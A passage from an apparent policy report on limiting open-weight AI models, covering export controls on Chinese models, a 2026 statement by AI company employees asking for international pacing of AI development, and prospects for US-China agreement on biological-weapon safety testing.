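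Such a ban might also deter opportunistic attackers who would not search for long. But Lambert points out that a determined attacker could very easily get the model from China if Chinese law still allowed it. The government would also usually act only after the model was published, because a Chinese developer does not need American permission to release one.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. But a ban that covered derived models would be hard to police even among law-abiding companies, because a business might buy software without knowing that its supplier had fine-tuned a Chinese model.

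MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres and customers. He proposes cooperating with China and requiring any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to pass American safety tests. The requirement would give Chinese companies a reason to take part, though it would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from American customers.

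### "Pacing the Frontier" and international limits

Supporters of halt powers can accept the displacement argument and conclude that governments should act together. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324 on 2 August. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

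A statement on AI research done by AI, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not ask for limits on open weights, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a country that stops its own developers from releasing open weights has less to lose if its rivals stop as well.

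The signatories' employers also have a commercial interest in how such a limit would work. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve the leading companies' advantage, while a ceiling on ability would let competitors catch up. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Pachocki has also warned that no laboratory can align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September. But rivals might overtake a country that slowed down alone, so an agreement would have to bind China too. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models and that the world is not close to reaching one. Amodei is more hopeful about a narrow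 agreement. He wants global testing and thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI from helping anyone make biological weapons, because such weapons would threaten China as well.

An agreement on dangerous biology could start with only some countries, because few have companies that can train a frontier model. The United States and China would have to agree on which tests a model must pass before anyone publishes its weights, and each would need a way to check that the other was enforcing them. MacCarthy wrote in August that the two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. The November chip rule could make China less willing to agree to limits, or give the United States something to offer in return.
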